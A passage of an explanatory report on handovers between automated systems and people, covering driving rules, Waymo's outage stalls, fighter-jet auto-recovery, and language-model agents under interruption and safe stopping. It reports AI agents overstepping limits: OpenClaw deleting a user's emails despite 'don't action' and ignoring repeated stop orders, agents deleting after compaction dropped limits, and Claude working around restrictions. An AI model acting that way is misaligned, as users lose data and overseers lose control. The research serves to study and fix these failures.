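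Each mode has a fallback controller that is known to be stable. When a mode begins, the algorithm checks whether it has gathered enough data about that mode to certify a learned controller. If not, it uses the fallback. It keeps the chosen controller until the next mode begins, and it uses the fallback less often as data accumulates.

The algorithm also calculates how many steps the system must spend in each mode before it moves on:

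τ = (ln *ρ* + ln *χ* − ln *α*) / (−ln(1 − *η*))

This resembles the earlier dwell-time formula. The outgoing controller removes at least a fraction *η* of the system's energy at each step. *ρ* and *χ* reflect how unevenly the outgoing and incoming controllers' energy functions weight errors in different directions. *α* sets how far the average squared error must shrink between switches, apart from an allowance for random noise.

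If *ρ* and *χ* are both 4 and *α* is 0.5, a learned controller that removes 10% of the energy per step must run for 33 steps, and a slower fallback that removes 5% must run for 68. The same formula covers all four combinations of learned and fallback controllers, so the system can't leave a cautious fallback too early just because a better controller is available.

The guarantee applies only to linear systems and to average behaviour, and it requires a reasonable initial estimate of how each mode behaves. It covers planned changes of mode but not emergencies. If the car's learned controller had to run for another 33 steps, the backup couldn't brake for the lorry, so an emergency monitor would have to be able to ignore the minimum stay.

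### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out a complete sequence of steps for cars with automated lane-keeping. These cars steer themselves and control their speed on motorway-like roads. The driver doesn't have to watch the road but must be available to take over. The original rules allowed up to 60 kilometres per hour, and the version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130.

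The car has to check that the driver is available before it needs them. It looks for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and must have detected at least two different signs within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must ask immediately.

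The request then follows a fixed sequence:

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | It shows a visual warning along with a sound or vibration, turns off any entertainment on its built-in screens, and keeps driving |
| By 4 seconds | It makes the warning stronger and adds a physical signal, such as vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver still hasn't taken over, it turns on its hazard lights and begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop |

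The car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared during this manoeuvre. It must choose the least risky stopping place it can reach. The rules allow a system to operate above 60 kilometres per hour only if it can change lanes to reach that place, for example on the hard shoulder. If a lane change is too dangerous, the car stops in its own lane and stays there until a person drives it away. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre without first waiting ten seconds.

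For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue its takeover request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. At 130 kilometres per hour, it travels 361 metres during a ten-second wait for the driver and needs another 163 metres to stop, so it must issue the request at least 524 metres before the exit. This is close to Zilberstein's requirement, since the car never relies on a person to avoid a dead end.

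If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to the request, the regulation also requires the car to confirm that they are paying attention, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road. The car may then gradually reduce its steering support.

Ten seconds would have been enough for most, but not all, drivers in the earlier experiments to respond, and their steering took longer still to settle. The regulation partly allows for this by letting a driver take over during the minimum-risk manoeuvre, but it doesn't require the car to keep helping until the driver is steering normally again.

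These rules are still current in December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four later supplements, and none of their descriptions mentions a change to the takeover sequence. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect about a month later. But a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to the part that would become Regulation 185, so that part can't take effect before late January 2027.

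The new rules also cover cars with no driver to take over, so where the car stops matters even more. In April 2026, the engineering body SAE pointed out that the proposed text did not require companies to report a car that had stopped successfully but in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars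 to pull over and park.

During the December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Some cars must have stopped more than once, because Waymo's fleet in the city was only about 1,000 (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), although some accounts treat a similar figure as a number of cars. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. An emergency dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline for first responders spent 53 minutes on hold (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*).

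For example, suppose 1,000 cars each reach a dark junction every five minutes, and remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. If the cars ask for help at 20% of junctions, they make 40 requests a minute, which the workers can just handle. If they ask at 30%, they make 60, and a queue forms. The queue grows until about 333 cars are waiting, then levels off because waiting cars don't reach any more junctions. By then, each request takes more than eight minutes to answer.

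The numbers are invented, but in this example a small increase in caution can immobilise a third of the fleet. The real situation was probably worse in one respect, because some robotaxis were blocking others, according to Stanford CIS, a centre that studies technology and law. Remote workers might therefore need to move particular cars first, which is difficult if they treat each request separately.

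Stopping to ask for help at a confusing junction is sensible for a single car, but it works only if help is available. The power cut made hundreds of cars need help at the same time. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars (Fortune (2025)).

Waymo's main technical remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also leaves the cars to make more of these decisions alone. Each car could also have a second fallback that doesn't depend on a remote worker, such as pulling over if nobody answers within 30 seconds. It would have to do this before traffic blocked its way to the kerb.

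Stalled robotaxis continued to disrupt traffic in 2026. In July, San Francisco's mayor asked for state standards for robotaxis during emergencies and major events, after stalled Waymo cars worsened traffic jams on Independence Day (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo again paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused more jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

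### When a sudden takeover is right

Asking for help is useless if the only person who could respond is unconscious. Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns, or fly into the ground because they are disoriented or concentrating on a target. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of deaths in F-16s happen when a pilot flies into terrain.

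The Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. Auto GCAS is a form of runtime assurance in which the main controller is a person, the pilot. It continually calculates whether the aircraft can still pull up in time to avoid hitting the ground. When it is almost too late, Auto GCAS takes control and pulls up without waiting for the pilot.

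The steeper the dive, the higher the system has to act. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 250 metres per second, takes one second to begin its recovery, and can then curve its path upwards at 40 metres per second squared. It loses about 330 metres of height before levelling out from a 30-degree dive, and about 1,000 metres from a 60-degree dive. The system may therefore have to take over well above the ground. Popular Science describes two rescues of unconscious pilots in which it did so at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet, or roughly 800 and 1,200 metres.

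The system waits this long because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. An early takeover would spoil a planned attack, and pilots would soon want to switch the system off. Its first rescue came during a steep attack on a ground target, when it took over "at the very last possible second" (Air & Space Forces Magazine). By then a capable pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so, so a false alarm is less likely.

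Auto GCAS needs control only until the aircraft is safely clear of the ground, and the pilot can override it (Defence Blog). Both pilots in the Popular Science account regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft. Because the aircraft was already recovering from its dive when they got control back, they had more time to work out what had happened than they would have had during the dive.

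AFRL credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain. *Auto GCAS*, a page from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, reports 13 pilots saved in 12 rescues, perhaps because its count is more recent. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin both have an interest in the system's success, and these totals leave out unnecessary takeovers. Still, a pilot who is unconscious in a dive has little chance without it, so at least some of the rescues are convincing.

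Auto GCAS takes over suddenly, but it avoids the usual problems of a sudden handover because it is ready. It has been tracking the aircraft's speed, height and direction all along, as an idle controller tracks a valve. It also doesn't need information about the pilot's plan, because pulling up is the right response to an imminent crash whatever the mission is. A program that took over suddenly to continue the attack would need much more information.

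Regulation 157 makes a similar exception. If a collision is so close that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can't prevent it, the car must brake as hard as necessary, and may swerve, without first asking the driver to take over. It may also delay giving up control until the danger has passed.

In each case, the system can wait only while it can still recover. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg waited too long. When its built-in delay ended, neither the car nor its operator could have stopped in time.

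## How well do language-model agents cope with a change in the middle of a task?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a change in the middle of a language-model agent's task often goes wrong, even though it ought to be easier to manage than handing control of a moving car back to its driver. An AI assistant rearranging a calendar can usually pause for as long as its user likes, while a car that needs its driver at motorway speed has only a few seconds before it must act alone.

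These assistants are language-model agents, in which a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, chooses one action at a time, such as a click or a command. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context, the text it works from. The context also contains the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and whatever it has read. Software can edit all of this, so in principle an engineer can correct an agent's memory as directly as the tank controller's.

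As with the bridge drone, a user can give the agent a new instruction, set a new limit on what it may do, or take over the work. Researchers have tested new instructions most thoroughly. Their work on limits is mostly about those the user set at the start, and they have measured very little of what happens when people take over.

### New instructions during web tasks

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, introduced InterruptBench, a test of agents that use websites. It has 165 tasks on a forum, a code-hosting service, an online shop, a shop's administration system and a map. The researchers rewrote each request so that the agent would need a further message to get it right. They did this in three ways:

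- **Addition:** the request leaves out a necessary detail, and the user supplies it later.
- **Revision:** the request contains a mistake, and the user corrects it.
- **Retraction:** the request includes an extra condition, and the user removes it.

To time the message, they first ran the agent on the rewritten request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run and inserted the message after 60% of those actions. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of six models completed, with the same model's figure without the message in brackets.

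| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

Agents that succeeded usually did so within about ten actions of the message. On additions, Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks by then and reached 55% after 30 actions. Haiku 4.5 rose from about 33% to 38%. Giving an agent much more time after an interruption therefore helps only a little.

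One failure shows how an agent can read a message and still not act on it. The user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university, and the agent had already entered a starting point and requested directions. The user then changed the starting point to Randyland, a different place in the same city. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" box, so its answer was for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the box and calculated the routes again. Updating the agent's context wasn't enough, because the old starting point was still on the web page.

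### What the baseline measures

The gap between 54% and 2% measures how much the correction helped Opus 4.5, not how well it copes with interruptions. Zou and colleagues score both the interrupted and the uninterrupted agent against the corrected request, which the uninterrupted agent never receives. If a user asks for March's sales and then corrects this to May's, the uninterrupted agent reports March's sales and fails. To measure the harm of interruption, they would have to compare the interrupted agent with one that had the correct request from the start, and they don't report that comparison.

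The closest measure is the number of tasks that an agent completed without the message but failed with it. There were 1 to 5 of these per model for additions, 0 to 2 for revisions and 5 to 10 for retractions. These numbers are small partly because the uninterrupted agents completed few tasks. On retractions, Opus 4.5 failed 6 of the 50 tasks it had completed without the message, and Mistral Large 3 failed 10 of 21. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent doesn't always get the same result on the same task.

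A better hint comes from another part of the study, in which Zou and colleagues divided the missing information between three messages of mixed types. After all three, Opus 4.5 completed 42% of the tasks, compared with 52–55% when one message completed the request. The final request was the same in both cases, so receiving it in pieces may have made the work harder. DeepSeek-V3.1 also did worse with three messages (21% compared with 26–30%), but Haiku 4.5 did about equally well either way. The starting requests differed, though, so this is only weak evidence of harm.

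The comparison of costs has the same limitation. This table shows how many more tokens, which are words or parts of words, each model wrote per task when it received the message:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +138 | −785 | −1,061 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +671 | −202 | −137 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1,699 | −204 | +9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +186 | −49 | −330 |
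| Qwen3 | +38 | −99 | −156 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +89 | +1,146 | −287 |

An agent that has to satisfy an unnecessary condition may search for a long time, and the message ends the search, so the savings don't mean that interruptions make agents efficient. With additions, the average number of actions changed by no more than one, so the extra tokens were mostly in the text the models wrote between actions. Much of Haiku 4.5's extra text came from tasks that it failed with or without the message, where it wrote about 2,600 more tokens per task.

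Zou and colleagues also varied when the message arrived. Opus 4.5 completed 47% of tasks when it came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through, while Sonnet 4.5's completion rate fell from 47% to 42%. They conclude that smaller models cope worse with late messages. But their results for Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every website at three of the four positions. This looks like a copying error, so the conclusion needs checking.

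All six models date from 2025. Newer ones would probably complete more of the tasks, both when interrupted and when given the full request from the start, so a higher completion rate alone wouldn't show that they handle interruptions better.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, made the comparison that InterruptBench lacks, but on mathematics and programming problems, which involve no actions. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They let each model finish a problem once to see how much it wrote. Then they cut its working off between 10% and 90% of that length, inserted an interruption and let it continue.

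| Interruption | What the researchers inserted | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | A command to stop reasoning and answer | "Reasoning leakage": the model keeps working inside its answer |
| Soft | A request to answer sooner | "Panic": the model stops reasoning almost at once and gets the answer wrong |
| Update | A correction to the problem | "Self-doubt": the model questions the correction and continues with the old problem |

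To test updates, the researchers altered each problem, then gave the model a correction during its reasoning that restored the original. The uninterrupted model had the original problem from the start, so any loss of accuracy came from getting the correct information partway through. Accuracy fell by as much as 60% when the correction came late in the reasoning.

In one example, a programming problem gave the range of possible scores as 0 to *y*, and the correction changed it to 1 to *y*. The model noticed the conflict and went back to the original wording, even though it had been instructed to expect updates. Wu and colleagues attribute about 80% of the errors after updates to this kind of doubt.

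They then added a sentence after the correction, written as if by the model, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. Most models also wrote less than they would have by starting again, so they were reusing some of their earlier work. But the fix could be risky in an agent that reads emails and websites, because some doubt is useful when a stranger's text claims to be an update from the user.

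A model can keep working after a hard interruption. Models that had to cut their reasoning short on difficult problems sometimes wrote answers up to ten times longer than usual, and in programming tasks they continued reasoning in the comments of their code. A user who wanted an immediate answer would still have to wait.

A soft interruption, such as a request to hurry, can have the opposite effect and make a model stop almost immediately. On competition mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B did this in about 30% of cases when the request came 30% of the way through, but in only about 5% when it came at 90%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did it more often, in 53% of cases compared with 31% for the smaller model. Such requests reduced accuracy by up to 30% on the harder tasks.

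Wu and colleagues mostly tested models small enough for researchers to run themselves, because companies don't usually let outsiders insert text into a model's private reasoning. For the newer GPT-5.4 Mini, they used a substitute: they turned off its internal reasoning and asked it to write its working in the answer. All three failures appeared again, but the researchers warn that this doesn't test how the model normally reasons.

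### How often people step in

How an agent handles interruptions matters more if its user steps in only after the work has started. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, the user must approve each action but can turn on automatic approval.

New Claude Code users ran about 20% of sessions with fully automatic approval, and this rose to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. A turn is the work the agent does before returning to the user.

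These figures can be reconciled. A person who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but a person who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt the agent. More interruptions therefore don't necessarily mean closer supervision. Experienced users rely on noticing problems while the agent works, which Bainbridge argued people do badly when a machine rarely fails. When they do notice a problem, the agent is more likely to be partway through its work than if they had been approving each action.

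Part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people learning where the setting is. People who reach 750 sessions are also probably not typical of those who try the product, so the figures don't show how any one person's habits change. But the longest turns are clearly getting longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. During a turn that long, much can change, including the agent's own record of what it may do.

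### How a limit can disappear

A model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task nearly fills the window, the agent's software usually has a model summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary alone. Developers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out a limit the user set, the agent continues without it, and neither the agent nor the user gets a warning.

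Compaction is in effect a shift change in which the summary is the only briefing. The night shift on Piper Alpha could at least have asked the day shift about the missing valve, but after compaction the agent normally no longer has the full conversation in its context, so it has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described such a case. Yue had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete or archive, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Over about three minutes, Yue asked what it was doing and told it to stop three times from a phone, then ran to the computer to stop it. Willison (2026) quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction.

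Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The test probably missed the problem because the smaller inbox never filled the context window. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it reportedly tried to delete emails. Compaction can't fully explain why the agent ignored the messages to stop, because Yue sent them after the deletions had begun.

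Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with 100 sessions on a simulated inbox. No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, a user's message told the agent to continue without giving it permission to delete, and in 30 sessions it deleted emails anyway. The sessions divide like this:

| Was the limit in the summary? | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
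|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25 | 2 |
| No | 75 | 28 |

The before-and-after comparison isn't quite clean, because the message to continue came only after compaction. The table is stronger evidence, since every session in it received such a message. Agents that had lost the limit deleted emails in 37% of sessions, compared with 8% for agents that had kept it. In the other 47 sessions without the limit, the agents deleted no emails, so a user could easily have believed that the limit was still in force.

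When the user repeated the limit right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam. After a change like that, repeating the limit contradicts the rewritten task, so the user should probably restate the task as well.

Across a wider set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of users' limits on average. Many of these tests joined unrelated conversations to make the text long enough, which may make an early limit look irrelevant to the later conversations. But even on real programming work with limits written by people, no method kept more than 29%.

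The problem affects stronger models too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models on long tasks. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a program and was not allowed to copy the original, base its code on it or use the internet. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

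Salle and colleagues explain this difference convincingly. The agent can recover most of what a summary omits by rereading the files that contain its progress, but a rule that the user typed at the start may exist only in the conversation. This also makes the loss of a rule hard to detect from results, because an agent can finish the program just as well after forgetting that it wasn't allowed to use the internet. For the two models with the largest context windows, scores barely changed when compaction happened more often.

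Whether an agent's limits survive seems to depend on whether software keeps the user's own instructions, whatever it does to the rest of the text. Wang and colleagues also tested keeping the five most recent exchanges word for word and discarding everything earlier, which lost almost every limit they had placed at the start. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that limits disappear because software rewrites the text, not because it shortens it, but this test involved no rewriting. The paper cites a finding that agents solve as many tasks when software replaces old results with placeholders, although solving a task doesn't show that the agent kept to its limits.

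Wang and colleagues therefore had separate software pick out the limits and attach them to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the limits. The list must also be updated when the limits change. If a user allows an agent to cancel meetings and then withdraws permission, keeping both statements could be worse than keeping neither. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a similar result for facts. When earlier facts were reversed, memories that only added entries did worse than no memory, while removing the contradicted entries preserved accuracy.

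An agent may not respect a limit even when it stays in view. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude, which often involved working around a restriction instead of stopping.

### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments tests a new limit that arrives during an action. InterruptBench's retractions remove conditions from a task, so they usually give the agent more freedom. Wang et al. and Salle et al. study limits set before the work began. If a user withdraws permission to send email when the agent has sent three of ten messages, the agent is in a different position, because some recipients already have the old plan.

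The experiments also don't include a person who takes over and later gives the work back. If a user moves two meetings by hand, the agent's context still lists the old times until it checks the calendar again. The robotics researchers working with NASA had the same worry about people handing work back to a robot. Rereading the calendar would reveal the new times, but not that the user has promised a colleague to keep Thursday free. Driving researchers have measured how long people take to steer normally after a takeover, but counts of how often people interrupt Claude Code don't show how long they need to understand its work or how often they misunderstand it.

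The largest gap in existing tests is that they don't count the damage from half-finished actions. Suppose moving a meeting means cancelling the old invitation, booking a new room and inviting everyone again. If the agent stops after the first step, the eight people invited believe the meeting is off. An immediate stop obeys the user's command but leaves the calendar worse than finishing the move or never starting it. Checkpoints and undo could help, but a test would have to count this kind of damage to show whether they do.

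InterruptBench can't show whether an interrupted agent leaves things in a bad state, because its updates never invalidate work the agent has already done, and it scores whether the agent completes the final request. An agent could pass after leaving an unwanted item in a shopping basket, or fail without changing anything. A better test might give the agent a calendar to manage, record the calendar's state when the interrupting message arrived and again when the agent stopped, then count the broken commitments. It would compare agents that stop at once, finish the current step or reverse it.

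It should also count the actions an agent takes after its user tells it to stop. Yue was still repeating the order two minutes after first telling OpenClaw not to continue, and these studies don't show how unusual that is.

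## How can a software agent stop, hand over and resume without leaving damage?

An agent that stops when first told to can still leave damage, because stopping doesn't finish or undo the work it has already begun. Suppose an agent is paying 200 supplier invoices through a company's bank. A manager discovers that the money for invoice 47 went to the wrong account, withdraws the agent's permission to pay, and asks a colleague in accounts to finish the job. By then the agent has paid 120 invoices. It has sent a payment for invoice 121 but has had no reply from the bank, and it hasn't started the remaining 79.

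### What a bare stop leaves behind

If the manager simply switches the agent off, the colleague gets a list with 120 invoices marked as paid. The other 80 all look unpaid, so the colleague pays the next one, invoice 121. But the bank had already accepted the agent's payment for that invoice, and its reply was lost before the agent could mark the invoice as paid. The supplier gets paid twice, even though the agent stopped when told to and the colleague paid only invoices that seemed to be unpaid.

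A more careful colleague would check the bank statement first, which works if the agent's payment has already gone through. But if the request is still waiting in a queue, the payment won't be on the statement, so the colleague will pay and the agent's payment will go through afterwards.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Suppose the colleague follows a rule that gets the invoice paid within *T* minutes if the first request was lost, which means sending a second payment within that time. Now suppose the first request was only delayed, and its payment doesn't appear on the statement until after *T* minutes. The colleague sees the same thing in both cases until they pay again, so in the second case the invoice is paid twice. If the bank guaranteed to process or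 drop every request within ten minutes and to list payments within another two, the colleague could wait 12 minutes and then check the statement. Few services publish such a limit.

### A log written before each action

The agent's software can record each payment as pending before sending it, then mark it as completed or failed once the bank replies. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system built on such a log. If the software writes an entry only after the bank replies, and the agent is stopped between the payment and the reply, the log will have no record of the payment for invoice 121.

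With the log, the colleague sees 120 completed payments, one pending payment and 79 invoices with no entry. They still don't know whether invoice 121 was paid, but they won't mistake it for one the agent hadn't started.

Many agents also save checkpoints, from which software can restart them. A checkpoint restores the agent's own records but not the bank's. If the last checkpoint came after invoice 100, an agent that restarts from it will pay invoices 101 to 120 again unless it also reads the log. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested how agents resume after a pause and found that LangGraph, a popular kit for building agents, could repeat an action it had completed before the pause. Three other kits kept the completed work.

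### Requests that are safe to repeat

An idempotency key is a unique identifier attached to a request. The bank carries out at most one request with each key, and if the key arrives again, the bank returns the original result. The colleague can resend the payment for invoice 121 with the agent's key, without knowing what happened to the first attempt. If the first request was lost, the second one pays the supplier. If the first succeeded, the colleague gets the original receipt. If the first is still on its way, whichever request arrives second has no effect.

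Li tested how much this helps language-model agents, using six simulated services and nine recent models in 25,930 trials. The services sometimes hid what had happened to a request, and a separate record showed whether the agent had repeated an action. Even the strongest models, under instructions to do everything exactly once, did well only when checking could reveal the answer:

| What happened to the first request | Trials in which the strongest models duplicated it |
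|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

When Li changed the services so that every request could carry a key, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of trials. The agents attached keys in 98% of trials without any other change. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. When delays varied widely, even an hour of waiting per trial prevented fewer duplicates than keys did.

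The key also has to stay the same when the colleague takes over, which Li's trials didn't test. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) suggests computing it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the approximate time. That works when an agent retries its own request a moment later. But if the colleague's software uses the same method, it gets a different key, because the identity and time have changed, and the bank would accept both payments. For a handover, it is better to base the key on the debt, for instance "invoice 121, full payment", or to store the key in the log for the colleague to reuse.

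The same paper says that checking without a key leaves only "a small window" for duplicates, but Li's figure of 56% suggests that the window is large whenever a request is still on its way.

### Checking permission at the moment of payment

Software often checks permission when a job starts or when the agent chooses an action, then carries the action out later. Suppose the agent has already passed invoice 122 to a background process. Cancelling the agent doesn't cancel that process, so the payment can go out after the manager has withdrawn permission.

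*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) compares three ways of handling a payment that is already scheduled. Cancelling the task didn't stop the payment, and neither did preventing the agent from gaining new authority. The payment was refused only when the service that carries it out made a further check. Because the payment was identical in all three tests, the result is good evidence that permission should be checked as close to the payment as possible.

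Khan looked for similar gaps in six widely used agent-building kits, and tested four rules that most people would expect a stop button to follow:

1. While a person is deciding whether to approve an action, nothing that the pause should hold back goes ahead.
2. An action that the person rejects never happens.
3. When the agent resumes, it doesn't repeat completed actions.
4. Once the person has been told that the agent has stopped, none of its actions takes effect.

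None of the kits followed every rule that applied to it. All five that can ask for approval before an action had the same fault. If the agent proposes two payments at once and the larger one needs the manager's approval, the software holds that payment but sends the smaller one while the manager is still deciding. If the manager then rejects the batch because the supplier looks suspicious, the smaller payment has already gone.

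When Khan ran live models in the unmodified kits, actions slipped through in this way in 215 of 1,200 runs. Everyday work may be less exposed to the fault, since on a set of realistic customer-service tasks the models made changes one at a time, which doesn't trigger it.

Khan's fix is to put a separate gate between the agent and the outside world. The gate holds, refuses or releases each action. It blocked every violation Khan had measured and added about a millisecond per action. But it works only if every action has to pass through it. For example, an agent that also has the password to the bank's website can bypass the gate and pay suppliers there.

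A check at the gate also can't recall a payment that has already passed through, so it protects the 79 invoices the agent hasn't started but not invoice 121.

### One holder at a time

An old request can pass a permission check if the agent has got its permission back in the meantime. Suppose the agent's request to pay invoice 121 gets stuck in the network before it reaches the gate. The colleague takes over and pays the invoice through the bank's website, which doesn't use the agent's key. An hour later the manager lets the agent pay again, and then the stuck request arrives. The agent now has permission, so the gate lets the second payment through.

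Engineers can prevent this with a fencing token, a number that goes up whenever control changes hands. The agent starts with number 7, the colleague gets 8, and the agent gets 9 when the work returns to it. The gate stores the latest number and refuses any request with a lower one. The stuck request still has number 7, so the gate refuses it.

The spoken routine pilots use to exchange an aircraft's controls serves the same purpose, but it works only if both pilots follow it. A fencing token works even if the agent has frozen or never received the message that it had lost control.

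The token also makes it easier to find out what happened to invoice 121. Once the number changes to 8, the gate either has already forwarded the agent's payment or never will. If it hasn't, the colleague can safely send a new one. If it has, the only uncertainty is whether the bank received and processed the payment, and the colleague should resend it with the original key.

### Reversing a payment

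These measures can't recover the money the agent sent to the wrong account for invoice 47. That requires a compensating action, which reverses the effect of an earlier action as far as possible. In this case, it would be a request to return the money.

The idea comes from databases. A database normally groups related changes into a transaction, which either succeeds completely or has no effect. This works badly for long jobs, because a long transaction can slow or disrupt others who need the same data. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into a series of small transactions, each with a compensating action. They called the series a saga. *Accompanist* (2026) states the guarantee that either every step eventually succeeds, or one fails and the software reverses them all. For example, if a shop reserves a product and the customer's payment then fails,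 the shop releases the reservation.

That guarantee would be wrong for the invoices because the company owed most of the 120 payments. Asking for all of them back because the job stopped would create a new problem for each one. A saga makes sense when the steps are useless without each other, such as booking a flight and a hotel for the same trip. For invoices, the colleague needs to compensate only for the mistakes.

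*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to language-model agents. It records each action's inputs, outputs and reasoning, and which other actions it depends on, so that software can reverse the action even if the agent that took it is no longer available. This record would help the colleague, who has to know which account received the money before asking for it back.

Perera and colleagues wanted recovery to depend less on a model's planning. Their system, RAC, retries a failed action and looks for an alternative. If both fail, it works backwards through the log and reverses each completed action. On customer-service tasks, an ordinary agent succeeded in 82% of airline cases, compared with 97% for an agent with RAC. In telecoms cases, the rates were 45% and 99%. A case also counted as a success if the agent left the task to a human without making any unwanted changes.

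A harder test was closer to the problem of unfinished work. The agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. Perera and colleagues ran each method three times with each of two models:

| Method | Successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successes with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Agent with instructions on recovery | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
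| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

RAC did best, but three runs are too few to say how reliable it is, and every method failed with the stronger model. Perera and colleagues attribute these failures to hallucinations. In these tests, RAC still used a model to work out how to reverse each action, so a mistake in that step could spoil an otherwise accurate log. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because Perera's team couldn't get its published code to run and had to repair it.

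Reversal can also become excessive. In one scheduling problem with no solution, SagaLLM kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before stopping.

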